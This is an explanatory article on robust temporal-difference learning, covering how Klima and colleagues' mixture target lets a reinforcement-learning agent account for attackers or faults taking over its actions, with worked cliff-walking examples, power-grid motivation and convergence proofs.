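# Temporal-difference learning that allows for attackers and faulty controllers taking over an agent's actions

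## What does a learning agent normally assume about who chooses its actions?

Temporal-difference learning is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, where a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The agent estimates how much reward to expect from each situation, and after every step it corrects the estimate for the situation it just left using the estimate for the one it reached. Standard methods make this correction as if the agent will keep choosing its own actions. Richard Klima and Karl Tuyls of the University of Liverpool, with Daan Bloembergen and Michael Kaisers of CWI, a research institute in Amsterdam, dropped this assumption in *Learning robust policies when losing control* (2018) and then in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains* (2019). In their version, the value of a situation is an average over who or what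 might be in control when the agent gets there, which could be the agent itself, an attacker who picks the worst available action, or a fault that acts at random. An agent that learns this way can avoid situations where losing control would be disastrous, even if it never lost control in training.

### States, rewards and values

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward R(s, a), which is a single number. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. At each time step, the agent sees the state, acts, receives a reward and moves to a new state. In a power network, the state might be a list of voltages and loads, and an action might be opening a switch. In the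 toy problems researchers use to test these methods, the state is usually a square on a grid and an action is a move to a neighbouring square.

A policy, written π, is a rule for acting: it gives each action a probability in each state. The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of its rewards from now on. Some tasks never end, and then the plain sum may be infinite. The remedy is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks a reward once for every step of delay:

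return = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the third step counts for 8.1. In tasks that always finish, γ can be 1, so a late reward counts as much as an early one.

The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following some policy from then on. Once an agent has good Q-values, acting is easy. It looks up the current state and takes the action with the highest number, the so-called greedy action. Q-values also have a recursive structure, because the return from this step equals the reward now plus γ times the return from the next step. For a policy π this gives the Bellman equation:

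Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Σ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′)

The outer sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the inner sum over the possible next actions a′. The probability of each next action comes only from π, the agent's own policy, so the equation assumes that the agent always chooses its own actions. The outcome of an action can still be random, since P can send the agent to a state it did not intend to reach. But an action that π never takes has weight zero, however harmful its consequences. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, make this assumption explicit by treating the MDP as a special case of a wider model, the case in which the action carried out is always the one the policy selected.

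### Three learning targets

An agent that knew P and R could simply solve the Bellman equation. Usually it knows neither, and temporal-difference learning puts experience in their place. After taking action a in state s, the agent observes a reward r and a next state s′. It then moves its old estimate part of the way towards a fresh one, the target:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [target − Q(s, a)]

The difference in the brackets is the temporal-difference error, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose the old estimate is −10, the reward is −1, the next state has an estimated value of −7, and γ is 1. The target is then −8 and the error is +2. With α = 0.5, the new estimate is −9. Early targets are poor because they depend on other poor estimates, but they improve as those estimates improve.

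The environment gives the agent a reward and the next state, but not the value of that state. The value depends on which action is taken there, so the algorithm's designer has to decide which action to assume. Three standard methods differ only in this assumption.

Q-learning supposes the best action:

target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum runs over all actions a′ available in s′. SARSA, whose name strings together the state, action, reward, state and action that go into one update, uses the action a′ that the agent really does choose next:

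target = r + γ Q(s′, a′)

That choice may be partly random, which makes SARSA's targets noisy: two visits to the same state can give quite different numbers. Expected SARSA removes this source of noise by averaging over everything the policy might choose, at the price of a little more computation:

target = r + γ Σ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′)

If π is greedy, the average puts all its weight on the best action and the formula turns into Q-learning's.

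During learning, though, the agent cannot always take the greedy action, or it would never find out whether some neglected action is better. A common compromise is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent picks an action uniformly at random with probability ε, often 0.1, and otherwise takes the greedy one. Bloembergen, in *Reinforcement Learning for Critical Domains*, distinguishes the behaviour policy, which the agent uses to collect experience, from the target policy, which is the policy it is learning. SARSA uses the same policy for both, which makes it an on-policy method. Q-learning is off-policy because the agent follows an ε-greedy policy while learning the values of the greedy one. Klima and colleagues put the possible takeover into the target and use the behaviour policy only for selecting actions, so an agent can learn values that account for a possible attack even when nobody is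 attacking it.

### A walk along a cliff

Cliff walking, a small textbook problem, illustrates the assumption. The agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid of four rows and twelve columns. It starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right corner, and the ten squares between them on the bottom row are a cliff. Each move earns a reward of −1, except that a step into the cliff earns −100 and returns the agent to the start. The episode ends at the goal, and rewards are not discounted.

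The shortest route goes up one square, along the edge of the cliff for eleven moves, and down to the goal, which takes 13 moves and gives a return of −13. The route along the top row takes 17 moves. A Q-learning agent learns the route along the edge, while a SARSA agent with ε fixed at 0.1 learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid.

A square on the cliff edge, five moves from the goal, shows why. Suppose the agent already has the correct Q-values for perfect play. Moving right is worth −5. Moving up or left wastes two moves, so each is worth −7. Moving down is worth −113, with 100 lost for the fall and 13 for the walk from the start. Q-learning takes the maximum, so it values the square at −5 and ignores the −113. Expected SARSA with ε = 0.1 gives the best action a weight of 0.925 and each of the others 0.025, so it values the square at −7.8. The square one row up is a move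 further from the goal, and Q-learning values it at −6, worse than the edge. But no single slip from there reaches the cliff, so Expected SARSA values it at −6.1, better than the edge. Ordinary SARSA reaches the same preference more slowly, by sometimes slipping and learning from the result.

Q-learning's values are correct for an agent that will act optimally from the next step onwards, and such an agent would collect −13. But the learning agent still explores, with a 2.5% chance of an exploratory step down on each of the ten exposed squares, so it falls on roughly one crossing in five. While exploration lasts, the Q-learning agent therefore collects less reward than the SARSA agent, although it has learned the values of the better route.

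SARSA is cautious near the cliff only because the policy it evaluates includes random exploratory moves, so if ε shrinks gradually to zero, the SARSA agent ends up on the edge as well. These random moves also don't closely resemble an attack. A random move on the edge goes over the cliff one time in four, whereas an attacker in control of the agent at that moment would send it over every time. SARSA has no parameter for the possibility of an attack. Raising ε would make the agent more cautious, but only by making it act randomly more often during training.

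### Losing control of a power grid

In 2018, Klima and colleagues considered systems in which control is spread over many machines. Each controller runs its own policy on its own hardware, and any of them may at some point execute a different policy from the one its designers gave it. Their examples of causes are a hacker, an earthquake and a malfunctioning node. A failed actuator, the part that turns a signal into a physical movement, also makes the machine perform a different action from the one the agent selected. A takeover is any step on which another controller's choice replaces the agent's own. The cause may be an attacker, who wants the agent to do badly, or a malfunction, which is usually modelled as a random action.

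The 2019 paper starts from what its title calls critical domains, such as air traffic, transport and communication networks, security systems and power grids. Klima and colleagues worry that these systems depend so heavily on their parts that the failure of a few nodes, or an attack on them, can spread and destabilise everything. Their clearest example is the smart grid, which needs communication channels so that its scattered devices can manage energy together. An intruder can get in through those same channels. The interest was also practical, since a European smart-grid project called Grid-Friends paid for part of the 2018 work.

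The concern has since become less hypothetical. Poland's national computer emergency team, CERT Polska, reports in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) that on 29 December 2025 attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms and a large heat and power plant that serves almost half a million customers. CERT Polska (2026) later disclosed that the campaign had also targeted a second such plant. At the wind and solar sites, the attackers got into substation controllers and protection relays, uploaded corrupted firmware and deleted files. Help Net Security's *Poland's energy control systems were breached through exposed VPN access* (2026) recounts that grid operators lost much of their ability to monitor and control the sites remotely, though the sites kept generating power.

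This may not have been a takeover in the strict sense. In January 2026 the industrial security company Dragos said it was unclear whether the attackers had tried to issue operating commands or had only cut communications (The Hacker News, *Russian ELECTRUM Tied to December 2025 Cyber Attack on Polish Power Grid*, 2026). The Polish attack is good evidence that outsiders can reach the machines that carry out grid operators' decisions, but the evidence that these attackers then made decisions of their own is weaker.

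In *Hacking the Grid*, Zonouz (2026) describes a laboratory demonstration of that second step, in which he and his colleagues compromised a controller with malware. The malware intercepts the operators' legitimate commands and substitutes harmful ones. It could, for instance, open and close circuit breakers in rapid succession until transformers overheat. It closely resembles the attacker in the 2019 paper, who uses the same switches as the rightful controller and chooses the worst setting. But Zonouz's malware also sends the control room false sensor readings so that everything looks normal, whereas the agent in the paper still sees the true state even when it loses control of its actions. The term "robust TD learning" is also used for work on a different problem, corrupted reward data. In *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data*, for example, Maity and Mitra (2025) evaluate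 a fixed policy while an adversary falsifies a small share of the rewards.

The SARSA agent learns about its own slips from experience, whereas an ordinary learner in a critical system mostly cannot learn about takeovers that way. Takeovers there are what Klima and colleagues call significant rare events. If one happens every hundred thousand steps, an agent will take a very long time to see several in each of the states where they would do harm, and until then its estimates for those states will not account for them. Each takeover it learned from could also do severe damage, such as blacking out a city. And a controller may be unable to learn while an intruder controls it, so the agent may not learn even from the few takeovers it experiences. Klima and colleagues therefore have the designer tell the agent in advance who else might act, and how often, while the agent still learns from experience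 how the world responds to its actions.

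## How can a possible takeover be written into the learning target?

Klima and colleagues build the designer's knowledge of takeovers into the learning rule by changing only the value of the next state. They replace it with an average of its values under each controller that might choose the next action.

### Averaging over controllers

The designer specifies a set C of controllers, σ₁ to σₘ. Each controller is mathematically a policy, since it gives each action a probability in each state. The set always includes the focal policy π, which is the agent's own and the only one the learner tries to improve. The others might be an attacker or a broken actuator. The designer also supplies p(σ | s), the probability that controller σ chooses the action in state s. These probabilities add up to 1 in every state because exactly one controller's choice takes effect at each step. They can vary with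 s, so the designer can make takeover more likely in some states than in others. For example, if a pump accepts remote commands only during maintenance, the designer could set the takeover probability to 2% in maintenance states and zero in the rest.

Suppose the agent has just arrived in state s. What it can expect from there depends on who is in control and on what that controller does. Controller σ is in control with probability p(σ | s), and it then takes action a with probability σ(a | s). After that the expected return is Q(s, a), whoever chose the action, because the reward and the next state depend only on the state and the action. Multiplying these together and adding up over all controllers and actions gives

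V(s) = Σ_σ p(σ | s) Σ_a σ(a | s) Q(s, a)

and the update uses this value for the state the agent has reached:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ V(s′) − Q(s, a)]

The quantity r + γ V(s′) is the mixture target.

The two sums can be taken in either order. Summing over controllers first gives each action a total probability Σ_σ p(σ | s) σ(a | s), which is the probability that the machine takes that action, averaged over who might be in control. Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2018) call this the composite policy in *Towards learning to best respond when losing control*. The mixture target is therefore Expected SARSA's target, calculated for the composite policy instead of the agent's own. On the cliff, SARSA was cautious because the agent actually slipped sometimes. With the mixture target, the designer can include slips of any kind and frequency in the target without making the agent slip.

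Q(s, a) now means the expected return if action a takes effect at this step and control is uncertain from the next step on. When the agent is in control, it still takes the action with the highest Q-value. It can't affect what another controller chooses, but it can avoid states where a bad choice would greatly reduce the return. The agent may still prefer the same action in a dangerous state, but the values of the actions that lead there change.

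Instead of averaging over the possibilities, engineers have often used robust control, in which the designer starts with a set of systems that the real one might be and looks for a controller that keeps all of them stable. In their first workshop paper, Klima and colleagues compare their controllers to such a set, but they attach a probability to each and maximise the expected return, which turns the set back into one system. An attacker who could do severe damage but takes over only once in a million steps therefore has little influence on the values unless the damage is enormous.

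### An attacker, a fault, or both

With one attacker, C has two members. Klima and colleagues give the attacker a probability κ that is the same in every state, and leave 1 − κ for the agent. In Q(κ), their version of Q-learning, the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value and the attacker takes the one with the lowest:

V(s) = (1 − κ) max Q(s, a) + κ min Q(s, a)

With κ = 0 this is ordinary Q-learning. The same formula can also take this form:

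V(s) = max Q(s, a) − κ [max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)]

Q(κ) subtracts κ times the gap in value between the best and worst actions from the state's ordinary value. This deduction is close to zero when all actions are about equally good, but large when one of them is catastrophic, even if the agent would never take that action itself.

At the cliff edge, the best and worst actions differ widely in value. Five moves from the goal, the best action was worth −5 and the step into the cliff −113, a gap of 108. Under Q(κ) with κ = 0.1, this square is worth −15.8. One row up, the best action is worth −6 and the worst −8, so the square is worth −6.2 and the agent prefers it. Expected SARSA also gave the upper square a higher value, but by a much smaller margin, −6.1 against −7.8. With these Q-values, an agent using Q(κ) prefers the upper row once κ exceeds about 0.0094, a little under one takeover per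 hundred steps.

Those sums use the Q-values for perfect play, but learning with the mixture target changes those values. Once the edge square is worth −15.8, moving down to it from the row above is worth −16.8. An attacker in the upper row would now choose that move, and if nothing else in the table has changed, the value of the upper square falls from −6.2 to about −7.1. Two takeovers in a row can push the agent from the upper row into the cliff. Repeated updates include this possibility in the values, even though each target uses values from only one step ahead.

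Expected SARSA(κ) makes the same change to Expected SARSA. The attacker's part stays as it was, and the agent's part becomes an average over its own policy, including its exploratory moves:

V(s) = (1 − κ) Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a) + κ min Q(s, a)

If exploration goes to zero, this becomes the formula for Q(κ), and if κ goes to zero, it becomes plain Expected SARSA. Klima and colleagues warn that methods whose targets agree in the limit can still behave differently before they reach that limit, and may end with different policies that have the same values.

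A random malfunction needs no minimum. If the fault takes over with probability ρ and picks uniformly among |A| actions, then

V(s) = (1 − ρ) max Q(s, a) + (ρ / |A|) Σ Q(s, a)

When a fault replaces the agent's action with a uniformly random one with probability ρ, the mixture target is the same as the Expected SARSA target for an ε-greedy agent with ε = ρ. An Expected SARSA agent that explores on 10% of its steps therefore learns the right values for a non-exploring agent whose actuator misfires at random 10% of the time. The mixture target differs only in separating the fault rate from the exploration rate, so the designer can set each independently.

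Several controllers can share the same target. Say the agent is in control with probability 0.90, an attacker with 0.06 and a random fault with 0.04. The agent acts, receives a reward of −1, and reaches a state with three actions whose Q-values are 10, 6 and −50. The discount factor is 0.9. The agent would take the action worth 10 and the attacker the one worth −50, while the fault would get the plain average of the three, about −11.33. The next state is then worth

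V = 0.90 × 10 + 0.06 × (−50) + 0.04 × (−11.33) ≈ 5.55

and the target is

−1 + 0.9 × 5.55 ≈ 3.99

Q-learning would use a target of −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. If the old estimate was 7 and the learning rate is 0.1, Q-learning raises it to 7.1, while the mixture target lowers it to about 6.7. Most of the difference comes from the attacker, which reduces the state value of 10 by 3.6, while the fault reduces it by 0.85. Each takeover by the attacker lowers the value nearly three times as much as a takeover by the fault.

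The table applies other assumptions about control to the same three Q-values.

| Who may act in the next state | Value of next state | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Agent only, best action (Q-learning) | 10.00 | 8.00 |
| Agent only, exploring with ε = 0.1 (Expected SARSA) | 7.87 | 6.08 |
| Agent 0.90, random fault 0.10 | 7.87 | 6.08 |
| Agent 0.90, attacker 0.06, random fault 0.04 | 5.55 | 3.99 |
| Agent 0.90, attacker 0.10 (Q(κ)) | 4.00 | 2.60 |
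| Agent 0.90 and exploring with ε = 0.1, attacker 0.10 (Expected SARSA(κ)) | 2.08 | 0.87 |

### The algorithm step by step

For a small problem, where a table can hold one Q-value for every pair of state and action, the whole procedure is short.

1. List the controllers and their probabilities p(σ | s). Fill the Q-table with starting values, for example zeros.
2. In the current state s, choose an action a with the behaviour policy, usually ε-greedy.
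3. Carry out a, and observe the reward r and the next state s′.
4. Read the row of the table that belongs to s′. From it, work out what each controller would do there. The agent would take the highest entry and an attacker the lowest, and a random fault would give every entry the same weight.
5. Average the Q-values with these weights and the controllers' probabilities to get V(s′). If s′ ends the episode, V(s′) is zero.
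6. Move Q(s, a) a fraction α of the way towards r + γ V(s′).
7. Continue from s′, or from a start state if the episode is over.

Q-learning differs only in steps 1, 4 and 5, because it has no list of controllers and takes the maximum of the row as V(s′). The extra computation is small, because a program can find the row's minimum and average in the same pass as its maximum. For Expected SARSA(κ), the agent's share in step 4 is an average over its ε-greedy policy.

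The agent can learn with this procedure even if no takeover happens during training. It alone chooses the action in step 2, and the other controllers appear only as weights in step 5. If a takeover does happen, the update still works, provided that the agent records the action that took effect and not the one it intended.

### One table for agent and attacker

The agent can be trained without an attacker because an attacker who seizes the controls can take only the actions the agent could have taken, and the agent's Q-table already estimates what each of those leads to. In any row of the table, the agent's best choice is the action with the highest value, while the attacker's is the one with the lowest. The learner therefore doesn't need to estimate the attacker's policy separately, and the assumed attack changes with the Q-values. If the agent discovers that an apparently harmless action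 is worse than the current lowest-valued one, the learner will use that action as the attack in its next target.

In Littman's Minimax-Q (1994), a learning method for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, the opponent has its own actions and the learner takes the minimum over them. Both players move in every round, so the learner needs values for combinations of its own moves and the opponent's. Morimoto and Doya's robust learner (2005) also has a second party, a disturber, that acts at the same time as the agent. Klima and colleagues instead put one controller in charge at any moment and let the attacker minimise over the agent's own actions, so the learner does not need to observe an opponent's moves.

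Taking the minimum of the agent's Q-values assumes that the attacker knows those values and responds in the most damaging way. Klima and colleagues borrow this assumption from Stackelberg games, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other observes it before moving. Security researchers use such games to plan patrols, assuming that an attacker can watch the guards before choosing a target. An attacker with some other purpose, such as stealing electricity, might choose an action with a middling Q-value, and the agent would need a second set of values to predict that choice.

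The lowest entry in the table also has to be roughly right. For the entry to be −50 instead of its initial zero, someone or something must have tried the harmful action in training or in a simulator. In the cliff problem, an exploring agent falls off often enough to learn this value. Without experiencing an attack, it then calculates the loss from one by combining the loss from a fall with the assumed chance that someone will choose a fall.

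A learning method is model-free if it learns only from experienced steps, and model-based if it calculates with an explicit description of how the world behaves. The mixture target combines the two. The algorithm never uses the transition probabilities P, so the agent has to learn by trial what its actions do. But it does use the probabilities p(σ | s), which are a model that the update never corrects. If the designer sets the attack probability to 0.01 and the true rate is 0.2, the agent will keep learning values for 0.01 however many attacks it experiences.

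A recorded step consists of a state, an action, a reward and a next state, none of which depends on the takeover probability κ. A designer can therefore use one log of experience to train several Q(κ) tables, each for a different κ, and compare the policies before using any of them to control a machine. The finished Q-values do depend on κ, so changing κ means updating the table again.

### Why not make control part of the state?

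In a Markov decision process, the state is supposed to contain everything that matters for the future, including who is in control. The textbook approach is therefore to record who is in control as part of the state, so that "square 14" becomes two states, "square 14, agent in control" and "square 14, attacker in control". Ordinary learning methods would then apply without a special target.

Klima and colleagues considered including the current controller in the state, but rejected the idea. It doubles the number of states when there are two possible controllers, and the table grows further with more controllers. If chance decides afresh at every step who is in control, the extra rows contain nothing new. The value of moving left from square 14 is the same whoever made the move, so once learning is complete the two rows for square 14 hold identical numbers. The learner would still have to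 fill both rows from experience, and real takeovers are too rare for that. In a laboratory with no attackers, no takeovers occur, so the attacker's rows keep their starting values.

The mixture target calculates the attacker's part from the row of action values the agent has been filling all along. The agent can therefore become cautious before any takeover has occurred, and even when it cannot learn during takeovers. Klima and colleagues give this as the main reason for their choice. They also prefer the mixture target for its clarity. The transition probabilities belong to the environment, but the takeover probability is part of the agent's internal model and is chosen by the designer. Folding it into the state would mix the two, whereas in the target it stays visible as a number the designer can change.

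The October 2018 workshop paper addresses a stronger form of the objection, that losing control is just another Markov game and needs no method of its own. Klima and colleagues accept that it can be described as a Markov game. They reply that this class of games comes up in real applications, and that a general-purpose learner placed in the larger game would have to learn from experience that the attacker has the same actions as the agent, while their method uses this fact from the start.

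This argument is good when takeovers are short and independent of each other, but weaker when they last. An intruder who has control now will probably still have it a second later, so the two rows for square 14 do differ, because a move made under attack leads to a future with more attacks. A state that records who is in control can represent this, whereas a target with fixed probabilities gives the attacker the same chance κ whatever happened one step earlier. A learner that observes who is in control can also find out how a real attacker behaves, which might be less harmful than the worst case. The mixture target does not require the learner to observe takeovers, but it protects the agent only against those described by the designer's list of controllers.

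### Where the formula comes from

The formula for one attacker is older than the work on losing control. Chris Gaskett introduced it as β-pessimistic Q-learning in a 2003 conference paper, *Reinforcement learning under circumstances beyond its control*. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) presents the method as a compromise between ordinary Q-learning, which is optimistic because it always assumes the best next action, and methods that plan for the worst.

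The best-known method of that second kind was Matthias Heger's Q̂-learning of 1994, which uses this update:

Q̂(s, a) ← min( Q̂(s, a), r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′) )

In Heger's Q̂-learning, an estimate can only go down, so after one unlucky outcome it stays low however many good outcomes follow. An example that García and Fernández reproduce shows why Heger wanted this. One policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ and a worst case of 44 + 2γ, and another always returns 310 + 2γ. A learner that maximises the expected return takes the first, risking a return 266 lower for an average gain of 1. A learner using Heger's criterion takes the second. But when Gaskett tried Q̂-learning on a cliff problem with random outcomes, he found it so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good.

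His own method has the target

r + γ [(1 − β) max Q(s′, a′) + β min Q(s′, a′)]

With one attacker and a constant takeover probability, Gaskett's target is the same as that of Q(κ), with β in place of κ. Klima and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance and call the two methods comparable. In *SQT*, Soffair, Di-Castro and colleagues (2024) print the two formulas one after the other. They describe Gaskett's Q-values as the expected return if the highest-valued action follows with probability 1 − β and the lowest-valued one with probability β, a description that would fit Q(κ) equally well.

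García and Fernández write that β = 0 gives standard Q-learning and β = 1 the minimax algorithm. The first claim is true, but the second holds only loosely if minimax means Heger's rule. Heger's agent assumes the worst about how the world will respond but still takes its best action in the next state, whereas with β = 1 the agent expects the worst action at every step, as though it never had control. The survey also mentions an experiment by Gaskett in which β = 0.5 was as pessimistic as Q̂-learning, although the agent sometimes reached the goal. If β is read as a takeover probability, 0.5 means that an attacker makes half the decisions on average, so the agent has good reason to stay away from a cliff.

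The weight in such a target can mean different things. *Balanced Q-learning* (2021) also blends a target based on the maximum with one based on the minimum, but it does so to correct overestimation, not to model an attacker. Q-values contain errors, the maximum tends to select values that are too high, and the excess then spreads from state to state. Mixing in some of the minimum counteracts this bias, and the best weight depends on the circumstances of the learning. In Q(κ), the weight is the probability of a takeover, so evidence such as incident records can in principle help to set it.

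In their first workshop paper, from 2018, Klima and colleagues began with options, a standard device in reinforcement learning. An option is a course of action that an agent can choose to start and that then runs for a number of steps, such as "walk to the door". They treated a takeover as an option that the agent does not choose to start and that may be malicious. A "control transition function" determined who would be in control next, given the state, the action and the current controller. The first versions of Q(κ) and Expected SARSA(κ) came before the single-agent formula and were for two cooperating agents who jointly move through a grid. At most one agent was under attack at a time, each with probability κ/2.

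The second workshop paper, presented in Lille that October, kept the two agents and added a version for agents that cannot communicate. It also brought the weighted sum over controllers close to its present form and described how a controller with its own aims could have a separate Q-function. In the 2019 paper, Klima and colleagues simplified the account of control by making the next controller depend only on the state, through p(σ | s), and no longer on the present controller. They also added the single-agent algorithms and convergence proofs. Klima based one chapter of his doctoral thesis, *Multi-Agent Learning for Security and Sustainability* (2019), on all three papers.

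Klima and colleagues mostly made Gaskett's rule more general. His target has one weight and two fixed ways of choosing an action, the best and the worst. The 2019 target accepts any list of controllers, each with probabilities that may change from state to state, and Q(κ) is one case of it. The algorithms in the 2019 article use only part of this generality, since each has a single kind of adversary and a constant κ. The article also leaves out the longer takeovers of their first paper, but it suggests returning to malicious options in future work, with conditions for when an attack can begin and when it ends.

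## Does the learning converge, and under what conditions?

The learner calculates the mixture target from the same Q-table that the target then corrects, and the assumed attack changes along with the table, so convergence isn't obvious. Klima and colleagues prove in the 2019 paper that the Q-values converge in two cases. If κ stays fixed, they approach the robust values, a single table that doesn't depend on the starting values. If κ shrinks to zero during training, they approach the optimal Q-values of the ordinary problem, in which nobody takes over. Both proofs need a discount factor below 1, but the paper's experiments use no discount.

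### Why a fixed κ leads to one table

For Q(κ), the robust values are the solution of

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where V(s′) is the Q(κ) mixture of the highest and lowest Q-values in s′. Suppose for the moment that the learner knows P and R. It can then do a "sweep", which means recalculating every entry at once by putting its current Q-values into the right-hand side. The proof compares what a sweep does to two different tables, Q₁ and Q₂. Let d be the largest difference between them in any entry.

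If Q₁ has the higher maximum in a given state, at action a*, then the entry for a* in Q₂ is at most d lower. The maximum of Q₂ is at least as high as that entry, so the two maxima differ by at most d. The same argument with the inequalities reversed works for the minimum. In an average with fixed weights, each action contributes at most its weight times d to the difference, and the weights add up to 1, so the two averages also differ by at most d. The maximum, the minimum and the fixed-weight average are therefore non-expansions, meaning that they never enlarge the largest difference.

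Q(κ) takes a weighted average of two non-expansions, with weight 1 − κ on the maximum and κ on the minimum, so its two state values differ by at most (1 − κ)d + κd = d. The weights must be non-negative and add up to 1. *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) proves that averages with such weights are non-expansions. Klima and colleagues write that any linear combination of non-expansions is a non-expansion, which is too broad. For example, twice the maximum minus the minimum is a linear combination, but if two actions worth 0 change to 1 and −1, it rises from 0 to 3, although each action's value changes by only 1. This error doesn't affect Q(κ), because κ is a probability, so κ and 1 − κ are always non-negative and add up to 1.

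The rest of the sweep shrinks the difference. Averaging over next states uses the same fixed weights for both tables, so it cannot increase the difference, and the reward R(s, a) is the same for both and cancels. The discount then multiplies what is left by γ, so after one sweep the tables differ by at most γd. Since γ is less than 1, the sweep is a contraction. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, the equation therefore has exactly one solution, and repeated sweeps from any starting table converge to it. With γ = 0.9, a difference of 100 falls below 1 within 44 sweeps, whatever the value of κ.

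This reasoning comes from *Generalized Markov Decision Processes* (Szepesvári and Littman, 1996), a Brown University technical report, and *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model* (Littman and Szepesvári, 1996), a conference paper. The Bellman equation for optimal values takes an average over possible next states and a maximum over the actions in each. In a generalized MDP, other operations can replace either one, and if they are non-expansions, the equation still has exactly one solution. Q(κ) keeps the average over states and replaces the maximum over actions with the mixture.

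The same proof covers many other controllers. A broken actuator that chooses actions with fixed probabilities contributes a weighted average of their values, which is a non-expansion. Singh and colleagues show that picking the second-highest or third-highest value is also a non-expansion, so the proof covers an attacker who picks the second-worst action. Takeover probabilities may differ between states because the proof compares values within one state at a time. For their two cooperating agents, Klima and colleagues also need nested operations, such as taking the maximum over one agent's actions and then the minimum over the other's. Nesting non-expansions gives another non-expansion, so the theorem also holds for the pair, provided they communicate freely in training and build one joint table.

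But the general formula also allows controllers that the proof doesn't cover. One example is a controller that picks each action with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its Q-value, a common way of preferring good actions without always taking the best. If two actions have Q-values of 2 and 0, this controller's average is 1.76. Raising the 2 to 3 raises the average to 2.86. The average rises by 1.10 when the Q-value rises by only 1, so this is not a non-expansion. Learning may well converge anyway, especially if such a controller is seldom in charge, but showing this would need a different proof.

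### From whole sweeps to single steps

A real learner corrects one entry at a time, using whichever next state happened to follow. Szepesvári and Littman (1999), in *A Unified Analysis of Value-Function-Based Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, show how to prove that such a piecemeal method converges by checking a simpler one that updates everything together. The theorem that Klima and colleagues use requires a finite table, next states that really follow the probabilities P, bounded rewards, and learning rates that satisfy two conditions for every pair of state and action:

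Σ α = ∞ and Σ α² < ∞

The first condition keeps the learning rates large enough in total for an estimate to recover from any starting value. A pair's learning rate is zero on any step when the agent doesn't visit it, so the agent has to visit every pair infinitely often. The second condition makes the corrections small enough for chance variation to average out. A learning rate of 1/n on the n-th visit satisfies both, while a constant rate of 0.1 satisfies only the first.

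Klima and colleagues kept the learning rate at 0.1 when training agents for their tests of different attack probabilities. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to that training, but the grid was deterministic, so Q(κ) had no random variation to average out. In a noisy environment, a constant rate would leave the estimates fluctuating around the robust values.

The learner computes the average over controllers instead of sampling it, so convergence doesn't require a takeover to occur, and an assumed attack adds no noise to the target. But the theorem doesn't establish how many visits are needed for a good estimate.

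### When κ shrinks to zero

A designer might start training with a cautious κ and lower it gradually. Because Q(κ) deducts κ times the gap between the best and worst actions from the next state's value, its target never differs from Q-learning's by more than

c = γκ · max_s [max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)]

If the largest gap is 60, γ is 0.9 and κ is 0.1, then c is 5.4.

Klima and colleagues use a lemma from Singh and colleagues to show that this error does no lasting harm. The lemma allows each expected update to fall short of a strict contraction by an amount c, as long as c goes to zero. Any errors that c caused early in training then fade, because later updates keep shrinking them. If κ goes to zero and the other conditions hold, Q(κ) converges to the same Q-table as Q-learning. Expected SARSA(κ) does too, if its exploration also goes to zero.

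However, c vanishes only if κ shrinks faster than the gap grows, and the 2019 proof doesn't show why the gap can't grow without limit. Singh and colleagues supply this step for SARSA by comparing its estimates with those of two other learners that update the same pairs in the same order, one always using the maximum and the other the minimum. Both of these learners converge, and SARSA's estimates stay between theirs. The mixture also lies between the minimum and the maximum, so the same argument applies to it. A shorter argument bounds the Q-values directly. If no reward is larger than 100 in size and γ is 0.9, no Q-value that starts between −1,000 and 1,000 can leave that range, because a target is at most 100 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 1,000 in size. The gap is then never more than 2,000, so c vanishes as κ does.

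With a small, constant κ, the learning converges to values close to the ordinary ones, but not equal to them. Let G be the largest gap in any state between the values of the best and worst actions in the ordinary optimal table. Each sweep multiplies the existing error by at most γ and adds at most γκG, so the robust values differ from the ordinary ones by at most γκG/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, κ = 0.01 and G = 60, that bound is 5.4.

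A similar calculation applies if the designer never stops adjusting κ. *Asymptotic Boundedness of Value Iteration* proves that a lasting error of e in the updates leads to a final error of at most 2e/(1 − γ), or 20e when γ is 0.9. *Generalized ε-MDPs* defines a class of decision problems for such cases, in which the two summaries in the Bellman equation may keep changing if they stay close to fixed ones in the long run. The environment may also change, for example as a machine wears out. For transition probabilities that keep varying by up to δ, *Q-learning in Generalized ε-MDPs* gives an error bound of 2γMδ/(1 − γ), where M is the range from the lowest to the highest Q-value in the stable problem. The result holds for any non-expansion that doesn't depend on the rewards or transition probabilities, so it covers Q(κ) with a fixed κ. The guarantee is loose, since with γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01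 it allows an error of 18% of M.

### Exploration that fades out

Klima and colleagues' convergence proof for Expected SARSA(κ) with a fixed κ also requires a fixed exploration rate ε. With κ and ε both at 0.1, the value of a state is 0.81 times the maximum of its action values, plus 0.09 times their average and 0.10 times their minimum, which is a weighted average of non-expansions. Q(κ) and Expected SARSA(κ) converge to different value tables when ε is above zero, because Expected SARSA(κ) also accounts for the agent's exploratory moves, although the paper uses the same symbol for both limits.

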